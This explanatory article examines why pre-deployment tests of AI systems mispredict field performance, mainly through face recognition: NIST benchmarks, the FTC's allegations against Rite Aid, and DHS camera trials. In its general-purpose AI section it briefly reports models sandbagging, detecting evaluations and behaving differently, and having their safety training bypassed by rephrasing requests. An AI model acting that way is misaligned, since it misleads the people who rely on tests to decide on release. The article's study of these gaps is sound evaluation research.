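# When pre-deployment AI evaluations fail to predict field behaviour

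## What a pre-deployment test claims about the field

A pre-deployment evaluation of an AI system is a test run before release or purchase to learn how the system will perform or behave in use. A hospital may try a screening program on stored scans before buying it, and an AI company puts a new chatbot through exam questions and harmful requests before the public gets access. The field is the real setting in which people use the system, with its actual inputs, equipment, people and consequences. Companies base release decisions partly on pre-deployment tests, and public bodies base purchases on them, so it matters how well the results hold in the field.

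Face recognition shows how much test and field results can differ. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots. Those photographs were taken in near-ideal conditions, with people facing the camera. The same chapter describes later searches for one of the Boston Marathon bombers in a database of that size. Every algorithm found him from a blurred picture in which his chin was covered, but none found him from a second picture that was blurred, shadowed and shot from above.

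### From tested cases to field cases

A test result describes how a system behaved on the tested cases. To base a release decision on that result, the decision-maker has to assume that the field cases, which nobody has seen yet, resemble the tested ones in whatever affects the result. This assumption often goes unstated.

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* divides the missing knowledge into two parts: the range of conditions the system will meet, and how its behaviour under those conditions would differ from its behaviour in the test. Someone can know a good deal about one and almost nothing about the other. A shop knows exactly where its cameras hang but may not know how well the algorithm works on faces seen from the ceiling. An AI company may have studied its model for months and still be unable to list what millions of users will ask of it. Chan thinks testing everything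 is not a solution, because real conditions vary too much.

Chan proposes testing how well developers can infer a system's behaviour in new cases from its test results. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of one set of tests and must then forecast the results of a second set without running it. A developer who does little better than chance on yes-or-no forecasts has not understood how the system's behaviour carries over, and a regulator would have reason to ask for more evidence before release. However, the second set still consists of tests, so a developer who forecasts its results well may still be poor at predicting behaviour in the field. Chan also concedes that a developer might do just as well by running more tests and skipping the forecasts.

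As a working definition, a material condition is a feature of deployment that changes the result enough to change the decision based on the test. A test materially replicates deployment when it reproduces every material condition, even if it differs from the field in other ways. What counts as material depends on the decision. If a phone fails to recognise its owner slightly more often than the test suggested, this matters little because the owner can try again or type a code. A slightly higher rate of false matches at a football stadium is more serious because stewards throw out the wrong people. If only the mix of cases differs between the test and deployment, statisticians have formulas for adjusting the result, provided that someone has measured both mixes.

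### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who study experiments separate three questions about a result, and AI evaluation has borrowed the terms.

Internal validity is the degree to which the cause the tester has in mind produced the result. Suppose a company tests its old face matcher on pictures from a cheap camera and its new one on pictures from a good camera, and the new one scores higher. The difference in cameras may explain the entire improvement.

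Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam may be called a test of clinical skill, but a model that can pick the most likely of four answers has not shown that it can get the relevant facts from a worried patient.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, inputs, settings or outcomes other than those tested. The 99.9 percent result above was a sound measurement of searches with mugshots, but using it to forecast results with security cameras would have been an error of external validity.

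Controlling a test more tightly often improves its internal validity but weakens its external validity, because the tester gets a clean comparison by holding constant conditions that vary in the field. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring, are the usual example. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check* that critics have faulted both the internal and the external validity of benchmarks.

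### What can differ

A pre-deployment test can differ from field use in eight ways: the inputs, the equipment, the people, what users do, the setting, the outcome measured, the time, and whether the system detects that it is being tested.

The most familiar difference between a test and the field is in the inputs. Photographs get worse outside the studio, and chatbot users write things that no evaluator thought of. Chan's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and whose safeguards users bypassed shortly afterwards. Equipment can differ too, including the camera or scanner and, for a language model, the computing power used for each answer. Many current models do better the longer they compute, so a test that limits computing power underrates them. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, lists evaluations run "at a fraction of real deployment compute" among the shortcomings raised at its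 July meeting in Seoul (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)).

A population shift is a difference between the people or cases in the test and those in the field. In face recognition, the National Academies report that some algorithms have a false match rate ten, a hundred or even a thousand times higher in one demographic group than in another. The group that fares worst varies by algorithm. Many produce more false matches for East Asian faces, while some developed in China produce more for White faces. A vendor's average, measured on one population, can therefore be nearly useless to a shop whose customers are from a different one.

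The consequences of a system's output depend on what users do with it. Schwartz and colleagues say that ignoring this step is arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking. A benchmark scores only the output, but in use somebody reads the output, trusts or distrusts it, and acts. The setting also affects what that person does. According to the National Academies, people who compare faces for hours gradually become more likely to accept matches. This would matter much more for a border guard working a full shift than for a detective comparing two photographs.

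A test may measure the wrong outcome even if everything else about it is right. For example, it can establish that a program's summaries are accurate, while the employer wants to know whether the staff's work has improved. Schwartz and colleagues call accuracy a first-order effect and improved work a second-order effect, and they argue that static tests of single answers cannot measure second-order effects. Test results can also become outdated. Faces age, galleries of stored photographs grow, and vendors update their software, so the version in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Finally, some AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

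### Three kinds of biometric test

Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, has long had settled terms for how closely a test resembles field use. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) summarised the discipline's methods in *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* and wrote that the purpose of technical testing is to estimate field performance. International standards now distinguish technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

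A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of images. ISO/IEC (2007), the standard for this kind of test, describes its purpose as showing how well an algorithm can tell people apart. The best-known example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes how developers submit their software and NIST runs it on images the public cannot obtain, including mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border kiosks. NIST tests every algorithm on the same very large set of images, which makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat. The test leaves out the camera and how people behave in front of it, such as blinking or walking past too fast.

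In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system, camera included, in a mock-up of the intended use, such as a border gate or a remote identity check. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) reports an evaluation of this kind and treats algorithm testing as an important first phase before it. Each system captures its own pictures, so a bad camera lowers its score. But the volunteers know they are in a trial, and none of them tries to avoid recognition unless the organisers have arranged it.

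An operational evaluation measures a system at work with its real users. The standard for such evaluations, ISO/IEC (2012), explicitly excludes laboratory tests of the same equipment. In operation, lighting, crowding and staff habits all vary at once, so the cause of a bad result is hard to isolate. Evaluators also often lack ground truth. If a wanted person walks past a camera and the system raises no alert, nobody records a miss.

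*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* regards the results of NIST's technology evaluations as critical for judging whether an algorithm is ready for real use. The trade magazine SecurityInfoWatch's *Setting the Standard on Biometrics* says such tests are useful but generally do not reflect real-life performance. These positions are compatible, since a test can show which algorithm is better without accurately predicting how many errors it will make at a given door. The staff of the US Department of Homeland Security's Maryland Test Facility gave advice consistent with this in IDSL testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2022. They said a buyer should use NIST's results to shortlist vendors, then run scenario tests with images, galleries and demographics like those of the intended use, and choose the final vendor on the scenario results.

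### Error rates and the number of people scanned

Evaluations of systems that sort cases into two groups, such as ill and healthy, nearly always include three figures. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag. The area under the curve is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen case with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

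Such systems usually produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the ROC curve summarises performance across all possible thresholds, although a deployed system will use only one. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) tabulates the headline figures of well-known biometric studies and finds that most of them summarise the whole curve instead of performance at the strict thresholds that operators use in practice, and that they usually have no margin of error.

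In a face search, the system compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a set of stored pictures, called the gallery. A gallery of people someone is looking for is a watchlist. The match threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a match. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match.

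At a staff entrance that 200 people use each day, a face recognition system with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent raises one false alarm every five days on average. At a railway station where cameras scan 100,000 people a day, the same rate produces about 100 false alarms daily. If ten of those passengers are on the watchlist and the system catches nine, staff receive about 109 alerts, of which about one in twelve is right. The algorithm and its error rate are the same in both places, and only the number of people and the rarity of the wanted ones differ. The National Academies make the same point about casinos, where most patrons are not in any database of card cheats and each of them could be falsely matched. A larger database also contains more potential lookalikes, so as it grows the operator has to raise the match threshold to hold the false positive rate steady, and the system then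 misses more of the people who are in it.

Criminal investigators generally set no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces, say fifty, whether or not the person is in the database, so its false positive identification rate is 100 percent by design and a human reviewer makes the decision. If that reviewer wrongly accepts a non-matching face 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance among fifty candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The National Academies offer this as an illustration, and real lists may well be worse because their candidates are chosen for looking like the suspect. One percent is also roughly the rate of confident errors that a 2017 study estimated for the most skilled groups, who had three months to judge twenty pairs of decent photographs.

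### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

Field performance is harder to predict from a test for a chatbot or an AI agent, which can do thousands of things, than for a biometric system, which does one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report is a review by over 100 experts of research up to December 2025. Tests tend to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and they can also miss dangerous abilities.

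Part of the problem is construct validity. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are named after, because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions or have already seen the questions in training. In some experiments, models have also "sandbagged", doing worse in an evaluation than they can do elsewhere. In one study, a coding agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it, because the test checked whether the code worked but not its documentation or quality.

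Bengio and colleagues also argue that even a sound benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will behave with users. They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment. This goes a little beyond the result, since a tester who looked for those errors could have found them before release. A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, bears more directly on the field. It found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A model's accuracy on its own also does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will do together.

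The remaining reason is that nobody can foresee every way a general-purpose system will fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a variation that is obvious only in hindsight. More testing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and testers who find no failures may not have searched for long enough.

According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, a consensus is emerging across jurisdictions that the gap exists and needs closing soon. Meanwhile, developers have had to decide whether to release models despite the gap. In 2025, several could not rule out, from their own tests, that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, but they released the models anyway with additional safeguards.

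## Poor-quality face images in Rite Aid stores

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition between about 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters as they entered its stores. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in a federal court complaint that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had never tested its accuracy. The company settled, so no court has tried these allegations. Rite Aid said at the time that it fundamentally disagreed with them, and that they concerned a pilot programme that had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier. The FTC says the system was used in hundreds of stores.

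### How the system produced an alert

According to the complaint, each "enrolment" in the watchlist was a picture of a person whom Rite Aid suspected of wrongdoing, with a name and year of birth if staff knew them. Staff took the pictures from security cameras or the face recognition cameras, or with their phones, and sometimes photographed an identity card or a video monitor. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

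Cameras in the stores photographed everyone who came in, and the software compared each face with the enrolments. When a similarity score exceeded a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most enrolments, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

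The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. They had to compare the two faces themselves. Rite Aid's policy was to give them one or two hours of training, but the FTC alleges that the company rarely checked whether they had received it and that the materials hardly mentioned false matches.

### The missing accuracy test

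The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor for any test results, although the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in the contract. Rite Aid began with a pilot in a few stores. The pilot could have served as an operational evaluation, but Rite Aid did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expansion then listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again did not ask for evidence of accuracy.

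This is therefore a case of a missing evaluation rather than a failed one, because Rite Aid had no forecast that field results could contradict. The company also had no sound basis for its threshold, because it could not weigh false alerts against shoplifters caught without knowing how many false alerts the threshold would produce.

Rite Aid could have run a basic test without any information about customers by asking employees who were not on the watchlist to walk past the cameras. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) measured the false positive identification rate in a similar way, using videos of people known to be absent from the gallery. Such a trial has to be large. If 300 people walk past without a false alert, the tester can be about 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 1 percent, and a store with 1,000 visitors a day could still have up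 to ten false alerts a day.

The settlement would ban Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, Rite Aid would need solid proof of accuracy before deploying any automated biometric security system in future, and a programme to monitor it afterwards. The company would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm to consumers. The settlement still needed approval from the bankruptcy court and the federal district court when the FTC announced it.

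### Evidence of false matches

Rite Aid had little reliable information about whether its alerts were correct. Its second system let employees record an outcome, such as "Bad Match", but from December 2019 to July 2020 they recorded none for about two thirds of alerts. The remaining third included thousands of false matches, but it can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate because employees may have been more likely to record outcomes for some kinds of alert than others.

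The FTC therefore looked at where and when alerts occurred. One enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. If stores in New York and Los Angeles receive alerts for the same person within an hour of each other, at least one alert must be wrong, even if nobody knows who the two customers were. The FTC counted over 2,000 alerts that were too close in time to a distant alert for the same enrolment for one person to plausibly have caused both.

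Distance alone is weaker evidence, because some shoplifters travel. But travel doesn't easily explain the more than 5,000 alerts in those eight months that came from stores over 100 miles from the store that enrolled the person. Employees in the Bronx enrolled one picture in May 2020, and by July it had caused over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of the whole chain's alerts in that period. More than 99 percent of the picture's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of the picture's alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

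Geography exposes only some of the errors, because when the software confuses a Bronx customer with a Bronx shoplifter, the alert looks normal. The patterns also can't be used to calculate a false positive identification rate, which requires the number of people scanned, and they provide no information about shoplifters whom the system failed to recognise.

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose another way to detect false matches without knowing who the person is. If the gallery holds several photographs of the best-matching person, the others should also rank near the top when the match is true, but not when it is a chance resemblance to one photograph, caused by a beard or the lighting. In one of their experiments, when the top two results were photographs of the same person, the person searched for was in the gallery about 85 percent of the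 time. But half of the searches were, by design, for people in the gallery. The figure would be much lower in a shop, where hardly anyone is on the watchlist.

### What a benchmark score would have told Rite Aid

If Rite Aid had asked for evidence, a vendor might have offered a score from the NIST benchmark, or it might not have had one. According to *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), some vendors do not submit their software to NIST, and NIST does not test cloud services.

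In September 2019, while Rite Aid's system was running, NIST published face recognition test results based mainly on 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, along with smaller sets of webcam pictures, side views and press or amateur photographs. Even so, NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, match scores no longer separated true matches from false ones. In its next report, NIST (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from cooperative people in attended photo sessions and that accuracy declines with other images. Good results in these tests would therefore have helped Rite Aid mainly to choose between vendors.

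NIST had already published more relevant advice in March 2017. Its *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* reports a test of 36 prototype algorithms on 109 hours of video and concludes that recognition was much harder in the video than with portraits. Identity Week's *NIST report underlines realities in facial video analysis* lists NIST's requirements for good results, including image databases of limited size and field tests to calibrate the system. Patrick Grother, who led the work, added in NIST's announcement that users should have trained experts on hand to check the matches. According to the FTC, Rite Aid enrolled as many people as it could, ran no field test and left the checking to store employees.

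### Experiments with degraded images

The FTC attributes many of the false matches to poor enrolment pictures. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned straight to the camera, but staff regularly enrolled pictures that were blurred, dark or taken from the side. One employee told a vendor that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. Several research groups have measured how these faults affect accuracy, and their results only partly support the FTC's explanation.

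Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, used about 127,000 photographs of 26,400 people from a collection of public-record images. They used each person's newest picture as the probe and kept the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps or shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28, and checked whether the best match was still the right person. At the strongest blur, the algorithm ArcFace ranked a wrong person first in more than 1 percent of searches for women. At 28 by 28 pixels, it did so in more than 10 percent. Two other algorithms showed the same pattern. The difference between men and women was much larger than that between Black and White people.

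Bhatta and Pangelinan's team calls these errors false positives, but they differ from false alerts in a shop because everyone the team searched for was in the gallery and the software always returned its best match, however low the score. Degrading the probe image lowered the scores of true matches but barely changed those of false matches. With a fixed threshold like Rite Aid's, this would mostly cause the system to produce no alert for people on the watchlist.

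Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) used a threshold in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and drew a gallery of 167 from them. They searched the gallery with 167 altered faces, about half of which had a counterpart in it, and repeated this 256 times. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution one at a time. Misses rose as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer with most kinds of degradation, though low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

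These two experiments suggest that blurred pictures of customers cannot by themselves explain thousands of false alerts. But both experiments compared degraded pictures with clean stored ones, whereas Rite Aid's stored pictures were poor too. Alerts there were concentrated on particular watchlist entries, which suggests that the stored pictures were at fault, because blurred pictures of customers alone should have spread the false alerts more evenly over the watchlist. A threshold set too low may also have contributed.

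Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, explains why poor pictures might produce false matches. Algorithms work within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution, and their scores can be abnormal outside it. He showed that very small images, down to 32 by 24 pixels, can receive high similarity scores when compared with pictures of other people. False matches at a given threshold also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. These findings fit the FTC's account better than the blur experiments do, although Grother did not test Rite Aid's software or pictures.

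Facial recognition is also less accurate when the candidates look alike. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) tested whether two algorithms could find a person among six portraits when the other five showed the most similar people in the dataset. On photographs of real people, FaceNet was right 73.1 percent of the time and ArcFace 82.7 percent, compared with 95 to 99 percent in earlier tests. Much of the drop seems to come from the lookalikes rather than image quality. On artificial faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 94.9 percent when the other five faces were less similar.

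Norman and colleagues also tested the artificial faces in harder scenes. FaceNet fell to 63.1 percent and ArcFace fell from 95.6 to 88.4 percent when the scenes combined covered faces, turned heads and low light. Low light alone made almost no difference. Every line-up contained the right person, so these figures don't measure how often a stranger would set off an alert.

Artificial faces let researchers turn the same head by exact amounts, which would be very hard to do with thousands of volunteers. But the results may not carry over to real people. ArcFace scored 95.6 percent on Norman's artificial faces and only 82.7 percent on real ones, and the team had to adjust the strength of each degradation until the two sets agreed, which requires real photographs. Cuellar's experiment tested true matches by comparing a generated picture with an altered copy of itself, so the pairs did not include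 changes such as ageing or a new hairstyle. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may produce too narrow a range of faces, and that real pictures often have several faults at once.

### The Oxford critique and NIST's newer results

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that the NIST benchmark is a poor guide to accuracy in real use. They say its images are too good, its database is too small compared with those used to search whole populations or the internet, and its mix of people is unrepresentative. They acknowledge that 14 percent of the images now come from webcams at service desks, but think these are still very different from images captured on the street.

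The objection about the mix of people applies to Rite Aid, but the one about database size does not, because Rite Aid's watchlist of tens of thousands was far smaller than NIST's gallery of 12 million. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Grother presented one algorithm whose false match rate for young men, at a single threshold, ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550 depending on their region of birth. The FTC alleges that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more often wrong.

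NIST's newer results on image quality are better than the critique suggests. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that, in a March 2025 update, the algorithm in eleventh place matched webcam pictures against 1.6 million mugshots and put the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches. This figure covers only people who were in the gallery, and the test applied no threshold, so it doesn't measure how often a system would mistake an ordinary customer for someone on a watchlist.

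NIST's video tests are closer to conditions in a shop, because the people filmed are often walking and not looking at the camera. Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the algorithm failed to identify. The table also gives the number of false matches at which they compared the algorithms.

| Setting | People in gallery | Footage | False matches | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
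|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

A company that bought a leading system today would start from a much better position than Rite Aid did. Grother now says that a recent leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the stored picture is not too old and the images have only limited quality problems. He lists exceptions such as twins and covered faces. In his demonstration, current algorithms found him among 12 million people from a full-profile picture. But very poor images remain difficult. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* describes two benchmarks of low-quality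 pictures, TinyFace and IJB-S, as "far from being solved".

Video journalism has the worst results in the table, which Hom and colleagues attribute to footage in which people often have their heads turned well to the side and to uncontrolled stored pictures. The lack of control over stored pictures makes it the setting most like Rite Aid's in that respect. The test plan, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), includes convenience stores only as crime scenes whose footage an examiner studies afterwards, with no employee waiting to confront a customer.

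The developer ROC has asked whether NIST should drop images that every leading algorithm fails on, or give vendors credit for flagging them as too poor to use. Flagging would help shops, since software that rejected bad pictures would have kept many of the alleged problem enrolments off Rite Aid's watchlist. Dropping the images would raise benchmark scores without improving any shop's watchlist. A useful accuracy test for Rite Aid would have had to include the pictures that employees actually enrolled, because testing only pictures that met the company's written standards would have overstated the system's accuracy.

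## How cameras change the accuracy of the same face-matching algorithm

NIST's tests use stored photographs, so they don't test the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has studied the camera's effect since 2018 in staged tests called Biometric Technology Rallies, held at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro. Companies enter either a camera system or a matching algorithm. Volunteers walk through a mock security checkpoint, where the camera system has a few seconds to photograph them without help from staff. The algorithms then try to identify them from the photographs.

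A camera system in these tests includes the software that finds a face in the scene and picks the image to send on, as well as a lens and a sensor. The facility's staff know who each volunteer is and record details such as age, height and skin tone, so they can count the people a system misses and look for the reason. At the first rally, in March 2018, 364 volunteers took part in 4,368 individual system assessments, according to Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*.

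### One algorithm and eleven cameras

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, used the 2018 rally to compare eleven commercial camera systems. The systems photographed 363 volunteers in a controlled setting. One leading commercial algorithm did all the matching, so differences in performance between the camera systems could not be due to the algorithm.

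The team measured how long each volunteer took and the similarity score the algorithm gave to two pictures of the same person. They also used the enrolment photographs to estimate how much light each volunteer's face reflected, and fitted linear models to separate its effect from those of gender, age, height and eyewear.

People with darker skin took longer and received lower scores. Skin reflectance had the strongest effect of any factor and predicted the results better than self-reported race. It was also the only factor whose effect on the scores varied between camera systems. The effect was smaller in more accurate systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. A buyer who tested the algorithm with a poor camera could easily have blamed the algorithm for a gap that a better camera would have nearly closed.

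A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the match threshold. The study also used only one algorithm, so the skin effect might have been a weakness of that algorithm. To address this second limitation, Sirotin and Vemury (2021), who work on the DHS tests, analysed 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. For each combination, they built a model to predict a volunteer's score from eight characteristics and kept only the characteristics that improved the prediction. Face lightness stayed in 61 percent of the models and race in 6 percent, all of which also included lightness.

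DHS later added data from 2021. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023) reports that people with darker skin received lower scores in 57 percent of the models, across 158 combinations. The effect was common among the systems of 2019 to 2021, but a large minority did not show it.

Some of the other patterns also seem to come from how the picture was taken. Taller people received lower scores, which Sirotin and Vemury think is probably due to the height of the camera. Women received lower scores than men in many combinations, but in fewer than half as many when the stored photograph was from the same day. That suggests the cause is a change in appearance between photographs, such as a new hairstyle, which no checkpoint camera can correct.

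Exposure is the likely cause of the differences by skin tone. Vemury and Sirotin (2022), in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, found that commercial systems overexposed or underexposed faces and got their colours wrong. They suspect that camera calibration charts are part of the problem. The volunteers' skin had lightness values from 23 to 66, but the patches the paper highlights on one classic chart run from 36 to 65. An engineer could therefore calibrate a camera perfectly on those patches without checking how it captures the darkest skin.

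### Separating the camera from the algorithm

The later rallies ran each camera's pictures through many algorithms. The results form a grid with a row for each camera and a column for each algorithm. Differences in matching along a row come from the algorithms, since they all work on identical pictures, while differences down a column come from the cameras. The grid also shows bad pairings, where an algorithm that is good with most cameras does poorly with one. Pairings mattered a good deal in 2019, when only 12 of DHS's 97 tests of different combinations met the goals, according to Defense Daily. Those tests included iris and fingerprint systems.

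Testers normally can't separate the effects of the camera and the algorithm using a stored collection of photographs. If one group's pictures come mostly from worse cameras, either the cameras or the algorithm could be why testers find more errors for that group.

A stored collection also leaves out everyone the camera failed to photograph. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) reused pictures of 333 volunteers from the eleven cameras of the 2018 rally. One face picture per person from each camera would have made 3,663, but the collection had 3,324 because every camera failed on some people. An algorithm tested only on the stored pictures could have scored 100 percent even though about 9 percent of the attempts had produced no picture to match.

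At the 2021 rally, 601 volunteers tried five camera systems, which DHS combined with ten algorithms. Three quarters of the errors occurred when the picture was taken and one quarter during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The systems identified 93 percent of people with darker skin and 97 percent of people with lighter skin. The best combination made no errors on people with darker skin, so the gap was avoidable even with 2021 equipment.

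In 2022, DHS tested four camera systems with ten algorithms as 575 volunteers walked past the cameras in small groups over 11 days. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the best combination identified 97 percent of people. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that the organisers attributed 97 percent of the errors to the camera. Image capture caused most of the errors in 36 of the 40 combinations. DHS's Arun Vemury told Defense Daily that the cameras had either not detected everyone in the group or not photographed them. Several algorithms matched 99 percent of the pictures they received.

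The average for people with darker skin was 88.8 percent in groups of four, but nine combinations met the 95 percent benchmark for every skin tone. MeriTalk's *DHS Report Facial Rec Results Promising Despite Tech Issues* reports the same exposure problems as in earlier years, mainly for darker skin and to a lesser extent for extremely light skin.

The camera's share of errors could have risen from about 75 to 97 percent without cameras getting worse. Some of the 2021 trials had volunteers in face masks, which make matching harder, while the groups in the 2022 trials made it harder to photograph everyone. Algorithms were also improving quickly. *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (Vemury, 2022) shows NIST results in which one developer's false rejection rate fell from 28 percent to 0.4 percent between 2017 and 2022. As matching errors become rarer, capture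 errors make up a larger share of the total. The shares also depend on how DHS counts errors. It may well count a picture too dark for any algorithm to match as a matching error, in which case the camera's true share would be even higher.

### A face detector that failed on kiosk pictures

A face-matching system first has to find the face in the image. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues tested two kiosks that their operators were already using on a limited scale and preparing to install more widely. Of the 624 volunteers who used both, the first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two (0.32 percent) and the second of 44 (7.05 percent).

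The second kiosk used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library that developers download more than half a million times a day. To find out whether the detector was responsible, the team ran three freely available detectors on two sets of pictures of the volunteers. One set came from a careful enrolment session with a grey background and no glasses or hats, and the other came from the first kiosk. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector failed to find the face.

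| Pictures | OpenCV's older detector | Dlib's detector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment session | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |
| First kiosk | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |

The three face detectors performed almost equally on the enrolment pictures. The kiosk pictures were good enough for the neural network, but the two older detectors missed many faces in them. The failures therefore required both an older detector and kiosk pictures, and a developer who tested an older detector only on enrolment pictures would have had no reason to replace it.

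Failures were also more common among people with darker skin. For someone without glasses or a head covering, the team's model of the OpenCV detector predicts a failure rate of 0.28 percent at the lightest skin tone in the sample and 24.34 percent at the darkest. Cook and colleagues suggest this as a second reason nobody had caught the fault, since the average failure rate would have been low if most people in an earlier test had light skin.

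The evidence that the detector caused the second kiosk's failures is strong but indirect. The team did not run the experiment on that kiosk's pictures because the set lacked usable images of the people the kiosk had failed on. The kiosk also failed more often on older people, and the detectors did not reproduce that pattern, so something else in the kiosk may have contributed.

A January 2025 DHS report describes a similar fault at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints. DHS tested TSA's identity-check machines in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that capture and matching each worked more than 99 percent of the time on the standard machines, which compare a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity card. On a pilot system for PreCheck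 members, matching was again above 99 percent, but capture worked only 93 percent of the time because of the face detection algorithm. At these rates, the pilot system would handle roughly 92 of every 100 travellers without help, while a test of the matching algorithm alone would have suggested 99.

MeriTalk reports that the PreCheck prototype's capture rate ranged from 88 to 97 percent and was lower for volunteers with darker skin. It also says DHS was adding an option to take the picture manually. The failure rate is close to the second kiosk's in the 2025 study, but Cook's team does not name the systems it tested.

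### Phones that performed alike

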